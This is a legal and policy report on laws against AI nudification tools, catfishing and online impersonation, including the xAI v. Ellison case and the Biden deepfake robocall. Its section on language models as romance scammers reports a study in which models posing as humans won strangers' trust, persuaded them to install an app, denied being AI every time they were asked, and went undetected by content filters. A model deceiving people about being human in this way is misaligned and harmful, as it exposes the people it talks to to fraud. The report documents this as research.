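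The estimates of Grok's images of minors need the same care as those for adults. Bouchaud found that 2% of the images appeared to show someone aged 18 or younger, and identified 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 23,000 "sexualized images of children", which Vergnolle describes as child sexual abuse material. Many of these images would probably be illegal in England, where an indecent pose can be enough. An American prosecutor would have to prove more, and could not use the new offence for minors against a bikini picture, because it has the same list of uncovered body parts as the offence for adults.

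## "Nudify": laws against the tool

"Nudify" is a verb that people mostly use about apps, whereas "deepfake" and "revenge porn" are names for pictures and videos. PetaPixel's *Minnesota Passes Landmark Bill to Ban AI Nudification Apps* (2026) describes software that uses AI to make real people in photographs appear naked, place them in pornographic videos or turn them into sexually explicit chatbots. A legislator who starts from the word "nudify" is likely to think first of the software and the company behind it. In 2026 the UK Parliament, the Minnesota Legislature and the EU each adopted a law against such tools, and each defined the tool differently.

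### Why legislators turned to the software

In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had all known and trusted had made sexual fakes of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had made fakes of more than 80 other women. She did not know where the images were.

The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) later explained why rules on sharing were not enough. A platform can remove an image only after someone has found it. Prosecutors need an offender they can identify and bring before the state's courts, and more than half of victims do not know who made the fake.

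Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, report an estimate that nudification websites have more than 40 million visitors a month. They also report that in a recent study of the message board 4chan, 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The companies that offer the tools are presumably far fewer than their users, and easier to find because they advertise.

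Only Minnesota made "nudify" a defined legal term. The English offence concerns a "generator of purported intimate images", though lawyers still call it an offence of "nudification tools", as in Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In the EU, the Council, which represents national governments, focused on "nudifier apps" when it entered negotiations in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text instead describes AI systems by what they produce.

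### England: what the tool appears to be for

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". These images are realistic fakes that show someone in an intimate state. The thing can be a program, a file or an online service. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A director who consents to a company's offence, or connives at it, is also guilty.

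The maker's own intention does not decide whether this offence has been committed, although Mai and colleagues group it with laws that depend on intention. Someone makes a thing "for use as" a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that they do. The government calls this strict liability in its human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026). A developer who claims to have built a drawing aid but advertises it with "Undress Any Girl You Want" would have little chance of acquittal.

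Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool to make such images without the depicted person's consent. The ministries defended putting this burden on the accused by arguing that developers know what safeguards they built, while prosecutors would struggle to prove that there were none.

Parliament created a separate offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, possessing such a tool will also be a crime, with a maximum of five years in prison, but the offence had not come into force by late July. The offence for tools that make images of adults does not cover possession, so someone does not commit it just by having a nudify app on their phone.

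### Minnesota: what the tool does

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, applies regardless of purpose. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on nudification technology*, "nudify" means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let users nudify an image with it, or do it for them, and nobody may advertise such a service.

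Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The word has a narrower meaning in everyday use than in the Act. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026), a statement supporting the bill, describes AI tools that remove clothing to create "non-consensual explicit deepfake content". The Act does not mention AI, clothing or consent, so an app's owner breaks the law even if a woman uses the app to remove the clothes from a photograph of herself.

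The picture does not have to be explicit either. The Act adopts the wider of Minnesota's two definitions of intimate parts, so it covers a tool that only puts women in bikinis. It does not cover an app whose fakes convince nobody, or the sexual chatbots that PetaPixel describes.

The Act exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator". *Bill Summary H.F. 1606* (Pampuch, 2026), written by the legislature's analyst, lists no such exemption in the bill as introduced in February, but Pampuch's March summary includes it, so legislators added it in between. A skilled man can still use ordinary editing software to make a convincing nude of a colleague without putting the software's owner in breach. The exemption rests on the assumption that the harm is so common because the tools are easy to use, which is probably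 right, but it does not help the colleague.

### The EU: what the tool is for, or what its maker should foresee

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of prohibited practices. The ban has applied since 2 December and covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It exempts material if the person's consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Because the ban includes audio, it can cover a cloned voice, unlike the English offence and Minnesota's law.

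Cuatrecasas explains that the ban applies differently to providers, who develop AI systems, and to deployers. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if its design, training, architecture or functions make that result "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and it lacks reasonable and adequate technical safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to produce such material. A man who makes fakes at home for private use is not a deployer, so the ban does not apply to him.

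### Four tools under the three laws

The table shows how the laws apply to an app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs, a general image editor that will also produce fake nudes, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own computer), and two components that are harmless separately.

| Tool | England and Wales | Minnesota | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
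| Dedicated app | Covered | Covered if the results are realistic | Covered |
| General image editor | Covered only if a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use | Covered if it lets users nudify without skill | Covered if the result is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate |
| Open-weight model | Probably not covered, unless someone adapts it for such images | Uncertain | Uncertain |
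| Two harmless components | Suppliers probably not covered, but someone who combines them may be | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, unless someone offers the combination to others |

Consent can affect whether a dedicated nudify app is illegal. An operator who reliably checked that every photograph showed the user would have a good defence in England and probably would not break the EU ban, but would still be liable in Minnesota. Few operators seem to be that careful. In one study that campaigners cited to Minnesota legislators, fewer than half of nudify apps asked whether the person pictured had consented.

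**General image editors.** Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), whose audit Mai and colleagues discuss, asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image. 70% complied, and the other 30% refused because of some safeguard. Under the EU test, most of the services that complied would struggle to show that their safeguards were adequate. A refusal in one audit is weaker evidence that a service's safeguards are adequate than compliance is that they are not, because a more persistent user might have succeeded.

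In England the audit result would not be decisive. A service that people mainly use for jokes and party videos is not obviously a generator of intimate images, even if it will make them. The operator's conduct is also one of the relevant circumstances, so a court might take a different view of a company that kept the feature after repeated complaints.

The reach of Minnesota's law depends largely on how courts interpret the word "allow." If a company allows whatever it fails to prevent, it could be penalized for a single failure of a good safeguard. A court could instead decide that a company allows only what it knows about or tolerates, which would bring the law closer to the EU's.

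The most direct way for developers to show that their safeguards work is to request the forbidden images, which may itself be illegal. Parliament has created a defence for organisations that the government authorises to do such testing, but Mai and colleagues wrote in November that it was not yet operational. They found no equivalent in the United States.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people ask it for or block the results. Some developers require contact details and acceptance of a usage policy before a download, but Mai and colleagues point out that this only records who has the model. In England, the developer of a general model probably does not commit the offence, but someone who adapts it to make sexual fakes and uploads the new version does. The hosting site is exempt if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Mai and colleagues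 cite a study that found 35,000 adapted versions, hosted on public sites, that could generate non-consensual images of individuals.

Minnesota's law covers software that people download, but a model's developer might claim the exemption because installing the model takes some skill. That argument is weak because the exemption requires skill in shaping the output, not in installing the model. In the EU, it is unclear whether the developer has provided an AI system at all, since the AI Act distinguishes a model from the systems that people build on it. If the developer has provided a system, regulators still have to decide which safeguards are adequate when users can alter the model themselves.

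Mai and colleagues imagine investigators who seize a device holding several programs. None is clearly a generator of intimate images, but together they can produce such images. The English definition includes a thing "facilitating the creation" of such images, which could cover a component, but the reasonable-person test protects the supplier of ordinary software. Someone who combines the components for private use has arguably made a generator, but has not provided a service to anyone in Minnesota or placed a system on the market in the EU.

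Checking each component separately could also mislead a regulator. Mai and colleagues cite evidence that some editing operations restore a model's ability to produce nudity after developers thought they had removed it.

### Proving what a tool is for

Mai and colleagues report that by November 2026 there had been no prosecutions under the generator offences in England and Wales or in the United States. This is weak evidence about the English wording, because the offence for images of adults was only about four months old. Mai and colleagues expect prosecutors to rely on context, such as where a tool circulated, how its maker advertised it, and the prompts and filenames on a seized device.

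When there is no such context, experts might measure how readily a model produces intimate fakes compared with other material, or how much easier it makes them to produce. Mai and colleagues found no established way to measure either for these tools. This gap matters more under laws that require proof of the defendant's intent. Texas bans AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing such material, so a developer who can point to any genuine second use has a strong defence. In England the jury can decide what a reasonable person would think, based on the same model and advertising.

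Minnesota avoids the problem because the state only has to show what the software did. But its definition ignores purpose, consent and safeguards, so it covers more lawful activity, which led to the first major court case over these laws.

### xAI v. Ellison

The policy-tracking firm MultiState warned in *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) that the Act might face a First Amendment challenge because it regulates access to software rather than regulating unlawful conduct directly. xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the Act took effect. The company argued that the Act goes much further than stopping the spread of fake nudes made without consent, which it did not dispute is a legitimate state interest.

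xAI's main complaint about the definition was that it includes body parts people routinely show in public, so the ban covers pictures with no nudity. One of its examples was a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. xAI also objected that the Act makes no exception for political, artistic or medical images, or for adults who consent to an edit. It complained that companies are liable even without knowledge or intent, and even if they forbid nudification and enforce the rule.

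The state replied in its August filing that the issue is choice, not the number of bare body parts. A competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to be seen that way, but a fully dressed man whom software puts into a Speedo has not. This is a good answer when the man objects, but it does not explain why the Act also applies when he agrees. On consent, the state replied only that adults who want a nude picture can take one.

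The state gave two answers about satire that are hard to reconcile. It said that the realism test excludes all parody, but also that the strongman would be acceptable if someone made him in a program like Photoshop instead of with an automatic tool. The second answer suggests that an AI version could break the law. A realistic image of a shirtless politician may well look as if the chest is his own, however absurd the scene. A parody label, which took Kohls's Harris video outside Minnesota's election law, may not help, because the software produces the picture before anyone can add a caption. Photoshop is also an awkward example because it now includes a generative AI feature.

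The two sides also disagreed about what the Act regulates. If the Act restricts speech because of its content, it has to meet the same strict standard that one of California's election laws failed. Minnesota argued that the Act regulates a feature of a tool, and compared nudification software to lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which have little to do with reading the books. It added that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and admits that it can switch the feature off. The comparison is reasonable for a dedicated app but harder to apply to a general image generator, whose output is legal or illegal depending on what the picture shows.

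Minnesota answered xAI's objection about knowledge with the company's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts, 244 arrests and 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The state said that a company that can count misuse on this scale cannot claim to be unaware of it. The figures also show that xAI was enforcing its rules, which would help it under a law with a reasonable-steps defence but does not help it under Minnesota's.

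In the first ruling, on 31 July, the federal district court refused a temporary order stopping the Act from taking effect. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it, and the court thought the delay suggested that the harm was "not immediate", according to *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

On 4 September the court also refused to suspend the Act while the lawsuit proceeds. It again relied on the delay, and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announcement, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), reports no decision on the free-speech arguments. It describes the Act as "banning the publication of AI-nudified images", but the Act concerns providing and advertising the tool.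 The error is also unhelpful to the state, whose case depends on the ban not being about images.

A federal appeals court has since temporarily blocked the Act, MPR News reported, after the district court refused xAI's request to do so. The state has asked the federal courts to refer the meaning of "intimate part" to the Minnesota Supreme Court if the case depends on it, and that court could read the phrase more narrowly. Legislators could also narrow the ban by adopting the shorter list from the state's deep fake offence and adding a consent clause like the EU's. The ban would then no longer cover the strongman or the consenting adult, but it would also stop covering tools that put women in bikinis against their will.

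## "Catfishing": laws against false identities

Every nudified picture starts from a real person, and the laws on nudification tools protect that person. Catfishing can have two victims, the person whose photographs the catfisher used and the person who believed the false profile. The one American statute named after catfishing mainly protects the person in the photographs.

The word comes from *Catfish*, a 2010 documentary about Nev Schulman, a young man who fell for a young woman he met on Facebook. An older, married woman had invented her, using a stranger's photographs. MTV's reality series based on the film ran from 2012 to 2024 and spread the verb. People who say "I was catfished" mean they believed an invented persona, often in an online romance, not that somebody took their pictures. In *Catfish Bait*, a 2021 legal commentary, Cantrell calls the person in the pictures the "catfish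 bait".

### How the word dropped out of Oklahoma's bill

Representative John Jordan introduced HB 3024 in Oklahoma in February 2016. The first committee draft of the bill, the Oklahoma Legislature's *Catfishing Liability Act of 2016* (2016), made people "liable for Internet catfishing" if they knowingly used another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on social media to create false identities without prior consent, whatever their purpose. NonDoc, an Oklahoma news site, discussed the bill alongside one on revenge porn and described it as basically about online impersonation. The House passed it by 86 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *OK HB3024* (2016).

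The House version was so broad that a satirist could have been liable, as could a teenager who ran an anonymous fan account with a film star's face.

On 5 April the Oklahoma Senate's judiciary committee replaced the whole text. The new draft created liability for "online impersonation", and only for people who acted "for the purpose of harming, intimidating, threatening or defrauding such person". It added an exception for satire and parody, and a clause protecting online services from liability for what their users post. The drafts contain no reasons for the changes, but the House version would have been open to a First Amendment challenge.

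The committee kept the title "Catfishing Liability Act of 2016" but moved it to a separate section that would not go into the state's code. The Senate passed the bill 44–0, the House accepted the rewrite, and the governor signed it on 11 May. The law took effect that November as section 1450 of title 12. The text of that section in the Oklahoma Statutes, *Online impersonation* (2023), does not include the word "catfishing". The Oklahoma Statutes of 2026 show no amendment since.

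### Whose harm counts

Section 1450 applies only if the catfisher used "another's" name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness, so at least part of the persona must come from a real person. An AI copy of a real voice would probably qualify. The definition for photographs is written as if the person pictured is also the one complaining.

The use must be "through social media", which the section defines as electronic communication through which users create online communities. Dating apps probably fit that definition, but a scam that begins with a "wrong number" text and continues by text probably falls outside it.

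The catfisher must also have created a "false identity". This element is broader than the heading "online impersonation" suggests, because the catfisher does not have to pretend to be the person in the photograph. According to Cantrell, about a dozen other states punish only the impersonation of an actual person, while Oklahoma's law also covers someone who uses another person's picture to invent a new identity.

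The purpose element then removes much of what the "false identity" element adds. The catfisher must intend to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud "such person". Earlier in the statutory sentence, that phrase can only mean the person whose likeness the catfisher used without consent, and it is hard to read it differently a few words later. The word "Catfishing" in the Act's title is unlikely to change a court's reading, because the element is fairly clear.

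A typical romance scam therefore seems to fall outside the law. James Blake, a television presenter from Northern Ireland, discovered that a criminal network had set up hundreds of fake profiles with his likeness and used them to defraud several women. If he had sued under section 1450, he would have had to prove that the network meant to harm him, but it used his likeness only to get the women's money.

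Cantrell nevertheless calls the Act "perfectly tailored" to people in Blake's position. Her account leaves out the purpose element, as does the summary in *Oklahoma*, from Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws on the use of people's names and likenesses. Both describe something close to the bill the House passed in February.

Someone who believed the persona has even less protection. The Act makes the catfisher liable for damages to "the person or persons injured as a result", which could include a deceived person, but only when the catfisher also meant to harm the person in the picture. For example, a man might put his former partner's photographs on a dating profile to humiliate her, and a stranger who fell in love with the persona might then claim the cost of counselling. Under the House version, anyone deceived by the use of another person's picture could have tried the same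 argument. The Senate's rewrite removed that possibility and most of the protection for the person in the picture.

### A borrowed face and a generated one

The table compares the House version and the final law with the law of fraud, the crime of getting money or property by deception.

| Persona | House version, February 2016 | Section 1450 | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man uses his former partner's photographs on a dating profile to humiliate her | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless he also wants money |
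| A scammer uses a stranger's photographs to get money from a widow | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A scammer uses an AI-generated face that belongs to nobody | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A lonely man uses a stranger's photographs to win affection | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Neither version of the Oklahoma law covers the scammer's generated face, because it is not the likeness of "another" person. A chance resemblance to a real person would not change this, since the use must be knowing.

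Having a chatbot run the conversation would not change any row of the table, because neither version has an element about who writes the messages. The person who set up the profile still either used a real person's photograph or did not.

### Few cases and few similar laws

No court appears to have published a decision under section 1450. The *Right of Publicity Roadmap* guide cites court decisions on Oklahoma's other likeness laws but none on this one. One reason may be the purpose element. Another may be that the loser pays the winner's legal fees, which is a serious risk for a plaintiff who has to prove what a stranger intended. Many plaintiffs would also have to find out who the stranger was.

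Oklahoma law offers few other remedies for online abuse. In *Mayo v. Deckard* (2025), a family dispute over hostile posts rather than a false profile, a federal judge in the Western District of Oklahoma found no civil claim for harassment or cyberbullying in state law. Only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress survived the motion to dismiss, and narrowly.

Other legislatures have shown little interest. Cantrell found one similar bill, in Wisconsin. It left committee in 2017 but never reached a floor debate, and it died in committee when legislators reintroduced it. Greenberg wrote in *Cyberbullies go catfishing* that catfishing can get people into trouble in Oklahoma and about a dozen other states, but most of those states have the narrower impersonation laws that Cantrell describes.

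An Irish bill would go further by covering harm to the person deceived as well as the person impersonated. McCurry reports in *Catfishing could become criminal offence under proposed law* that Senator Fiona O'Loughlin has reintroduced an offence of impersonating another person online in a way that causes alarm, distress or harm to that person "or someone else". The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, and courts could order the offender to stay away from victims. The offence would still require impersonating another person, so using a wholly invented persona would probably not be an offence.

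Britain has no specific offence either. In a House of Commons debate, published as Parallel Parliament's *Catfishing and Social Media* (2017), an MP described a campaign by a woman named Sutton and a man named Matt, whose photographs a catfisher had used. Sutton recalled a police officer comparing the deception to "pretending to be a millionaire when you actually work on the bins". The MP replied that many people lie about their age or height, but a catfisher misrepresents everything, using a stolen identity. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves out catfishers who don't use a stolen identity. So does the ban the campaigners wanted, on using another person's identity.

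A 2026 petition to the UK Parliament, *Make catfishing a specific criminal offence under coercive control laws*, focuses on the deceived person and would cover emotional as well as financial harm. It had 44 signatures, and the government responds only to petitions with at least 10,000.

### Fraud and "purely personal" relationships

Fraud law is the main protection for people whom a catfisher deceives. The offence applies whether or not the face in the profile belongs to a real person, so it covers scams that no impersonation law would. But it does not protect someone who loses only time and peace of mind, and even a financial loss may not be enough for a civil claim.

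The leading example of catfishing predates the term. When the Illinois Supreme Court considered it in *Bonhomme v. St. James* (2012), the case had not reached trial, so the judges had to assume that the plaintiff's account was true. By her account, Paula Bonhomme, who lived in Los Angeles, met Janna St. James in 2005 on a message board for fans of the television series *Deadwood*. St. James registered again as a man called Jesse and conducted a romance with Bonhomme by email, letter and telephone, using a device to disguise her voice. She also invented about 20 friends and relatives for Jesse and wrote as them from separate email accounts.

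Bonhomme bought plane tickets to meet Jesse, but he cancelled, and St. James told her he had attempted suicide. In July 2006, when the couple were due to move in together, Jesse's "sister" told Bonhomme he had died of liver cancer. St. James kept in touch under her own name and travelled with Bonhomme to Jesse's favourite places. Bonhomme's friends exposed the hoax in February 2007.

By then Bonhomme had sent gifts worth more than $10,000 and run up therapy bills of more than $5,000. She sued for fraudulent misrepresentation, a civil claim that requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement to get her to act, and that she reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The court held, without deciding whether she met those conditions, that the claim belongs to business and financial dealings and that the state does not regulate truthfulness in "purely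 personal" relationships. Her expenses made no difference because she and St. James had not been doing business.

The judges added that other claims might be available to people in Bonhomme's position. She had brought some, including one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but the trial court dismissed them and she lost the right to appeal by leaving them out of the final version of her complaint. The ruling therefore does not show that such a claim would fail. To win a claim for intentional infliction, a plaintiff usually has to prove outrageous conduct and severe distress. Nineteen months of invented relatives and a faked death might meet that standard, but a few weeks of flattery from a false profile almost certainly would not.

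Courts have good reason to be cautious, because a general right to sue over lies in courtship would cover false ages, hidden marriages and insincere declarations of love. A narrower law could apply only to people who invent an entire identity and keep up the deception for a long time. None of the laws and bills described above takes that approach.

Some recent US measures focus on the person deceived. Shiel (2026) reports in *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* that dating apps must now notify users who have been talking to someone the app has banned for fraud. Users get the warning even if they have lost no money and nobody has shown that the photographs were stolen. But a catfisher who wants only affection may never be banned for fraud, so people in Bonhomme's position might get no warning.

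Even when fraud law plainly applies, it often goes unenforced. *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026) describes victims' common complaint that their cases are too small for federal investigators and too difficult for local police. The bill, which the House passed in September, would let local police spend existing federal grants on financial investigators, training and software for tracing cryptocurrency.

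### From "pig butchering" to "romance baiting"

The most organised form of romance fraud is popularly called "pig butchering". A fraudster spends weeks or months building a relationship with the victim, then persuades them to invest in a fake scheme, often involving cryptocurrency. The fraudsters themselves called their victims pigs, to be fattened before slaughter. In December 2024 INTERPOL (2024), the international police organisation, asked people to say "romance baiting" instead. Gout (2024) explained on INTERPOL's behalf, in *Words matter*, that the old term dehumanises victims and may deter them from seeking help or giving information to the police, while the new one draws attention to what the fraudsters do.

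INTERPOL also changed the term in at least one of its earlier news stories. INTERPOL's argument is reasonable and resembles the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's case against "revenge porn", but INTERPOL gave no figures in either statement on whether the old name reduced reporting. Journalists still use the old name, as Reddick did in September 2026.

The new term would also have a weakness as a legal definition. INTERPOL's description of the fraud includes fake friendships as well as fake romances, so a law that required a romantic relationship would not cover a victim who trusted a supposed friend with the same investment.

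### Language models as romance scammers

Romance baiting depends on large numbers of people typing messages, work that language models can also do. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them human trafficking victims forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% found targets and built their trust. Managers then took over to extract the money.

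One survivor described her persona as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a field chosen because most men would not ask about the details. The persona did not represent any particular person. But the workers also registered accounts with identities their employers had bought and used face-swapping software on short video calls, so a real person's name or face was often involved.

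All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. None described a scam that a language model ran from start to finish. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

To test whether a model could do the trust-building alone, Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, believing that both were people. One partner was a university staff member with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless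 app.

| Measure | Language model | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Overall trust score | Significantly higher (p = 0.007) | Lower |
| Share of volunteers' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

In a group of 22, the difference in installations was about ten people to four. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which could explain part of the difference. Ten other volunteers had dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger, and the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can win a stranger's trust over a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer. The models used are now old, so current ones may well do better.

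Some volunteers became suspicious but accepted an excuse. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write the answers, and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. After Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it.

Existing safeguards did not help. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same instructions to act as a human, then put questions such as "Are you a bot?" to them 20 times each. No model ever identified itself as an AI. They also ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged some, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking an affectionate joke for harassment. The early messages in these scams are friendly and contain no threats or requests for money, so a filter that checks one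 message at a time has little to detect.

People deceived in this way, unlike users of companion chatbots, do not know they are talking to software, so a rule requiring models to disclose that they are AI would protect them. But the rule would work only where a company controls the model, and scammers could switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

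## "Impersonation": laws that need someone to be impersonated

Oklahoma's senators replaced "catfishing" in their bill with "online impersonation", which draws on a much older idea in law. In 1874 the British Parliament made it a felony to pose as another person to obtain property, after a butcher from Australia had claimed to be the missing heir to the Tichborne estates. US federal law has long punished people who pretend to be a federal official and act as one, or use the pretence to get money.

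Most impersonation laws require someone to falsely claim to be a real person or body. The claim usually has to be believable, and the person making it must usually have a wrongful purpose, such as fraud. A victim who sues may also have to prove a loss. An invented persona, however convincing, normally falls outside these laws because no real person or body is being impersonated.

### California and Texas

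In 2010 California's legislature unanimously passed a bill that State Senator Joe Simitian promoted as a measure against "e-personation", according to eWeek. The statute does not use that term. The offence, in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 528.5* (2024), applies to anyone who "knowingly and without consent credibly impersonates another actual person" online or by other electronic means to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it, or would have. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, and anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue.

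In California, the intended victim can be anyone, whereas Oklahoma's Act requires an intent to harm the person in the picture. A scammer who writes to a widow as the television presenter James Blake to get her money could therefore be guilty in California. He would be harder to prosecute if he used Blake's photographs but gave an invented name, because the widow would not believe she was talking to Blake.

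The law can apply without sophisticated technology. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a California prosecution that followed a Facebook argument about a church opening during the pandemic. The defendant allegedly posted violent threats under the other person's name, and someone alerted that person's employer. The blog also describes a lawyer who sued two clients over a website that disparaged him. The court let part of his defamation claim go ahead but rejected his claim under section 528.5. Visitors to a site that attacks a lawyer are unlikely to think he wrote it.

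A year before California acted, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2003* created an offence called "online harassment", now called "online impersonation" in the penal code. The bill originally required intent to "harass, embarrass, intimidate, or threaten", but legislators changed this to intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten. The current offence, in WomensLaw's *§ 33.07. Online Impersonation*, covers using another person's "name or persona" without consent to create a web page or send messages through a website.

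Texas has no credibility test, and "harm" includes any disadvantage, as the Texas defence lawyers Bennett & Bennett (2018) pointed out when preparing a constitutional challenge. Read literally, the law could make a parody Twitter account a third-degree felony, since a satirist who mocks a mayor in the mayor's name usually wants to put him at some disadvantage. Texas appeals courts rejected similar challenges in 2016, so a parodist there has to rely on prosecutors' restraint or on a free-speech defence specific to the case. California's law would not cover an obvious parody, because the impersonation must be credible.

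### The federal rule on governments and businesses

Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, 16 CFR Part 461, has banned the impersonation of governments, businesses and their officials or agents. The FTC can sue to recover consumers' money and seek civil penalties, currently $53,088 per violation per day, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Enforcement Priorities* (2026). The rule does not require proof that the impersonator acted knowingly. PolicyRisk's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams*, a summary of a federal notice, describes a petition to add that requirement.

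In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases and shut down 13 websites that were impersonating the agency (FTC, 2025). By June 2026 it had brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers (FTC, 2026). In one case it accused American Tax Service of posing as the tax authority, and another concerned a debt relief business that targeted older people. The agency's summary of the cases does not mention cloned voices.

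People reported losing nearly $1 billion to business impersonators in 2025 and about $920 million to government impersonators. The money obtained in two years is less than 4% of those losses. The rule's wording is probably not the main reason. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators that many scam call centres are overseas and do not fear the agency's lawsuits, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC’s AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026).

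The rule has one large gap because it doesn't cover impersonation of individuals, which the FTC proposed to change in March 2024. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would add individuals and extend liability to some firms whose products impersonators use. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* describes the problem as impersonation of "both real and fictitious individuals". The state laws don't cover a romance scammer who uses a generated face, but the final rule could if it included fictitious people.

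In *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, the consumer group Truth in Advertising lists examples it gave the FTC, including celebrity scams, fake dating profiles and virtual influencers.

The FTC held a hearing on the extension in January 2025 but has apparently not adopted it. Recording Law's guide *Deepfake & AI Voice Cloning Laws by State (2026)* listed it as unfinished in June 2026, and the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* still included the Impersonation Rule among current rulemakings in August. The FTC has since asked for comments, due by 30 November, on fake websites and social media accounts. PolicyRisk's *FTC Keeps Mail Scams in Check with Rule Renewal* describes that plan as covering impersonation of governments and businesses, and does not mention impersonation of individuals.

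### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message included the line "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, describes how he organised the calls in about two days. He sent the script to a street magician, who made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs software. Kramer then gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the telephone number of a former chair of the state Democratic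 Party, who was leading a campaign for voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. The company placed 9,581 calls, and confused voters began ringing that number.

The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, but the FCC found evidence that casts doubt on this explanation. On the morning after the calls, Kramer texted the magician "[s]hhhhhhh" with a link to a news story, and he later told him nobody could trace the calls. Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

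### A fine for the telephone number

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act. The Act forbids causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC did not have to prove that any voter believed the message. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of the seriousness of the conduct. Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

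The cloned voice was evidence of Kramer's intent to deceive but was not an element of the violation. He could have received the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. If he had used the AI voice and displayed his own number, the Act would not have applied.

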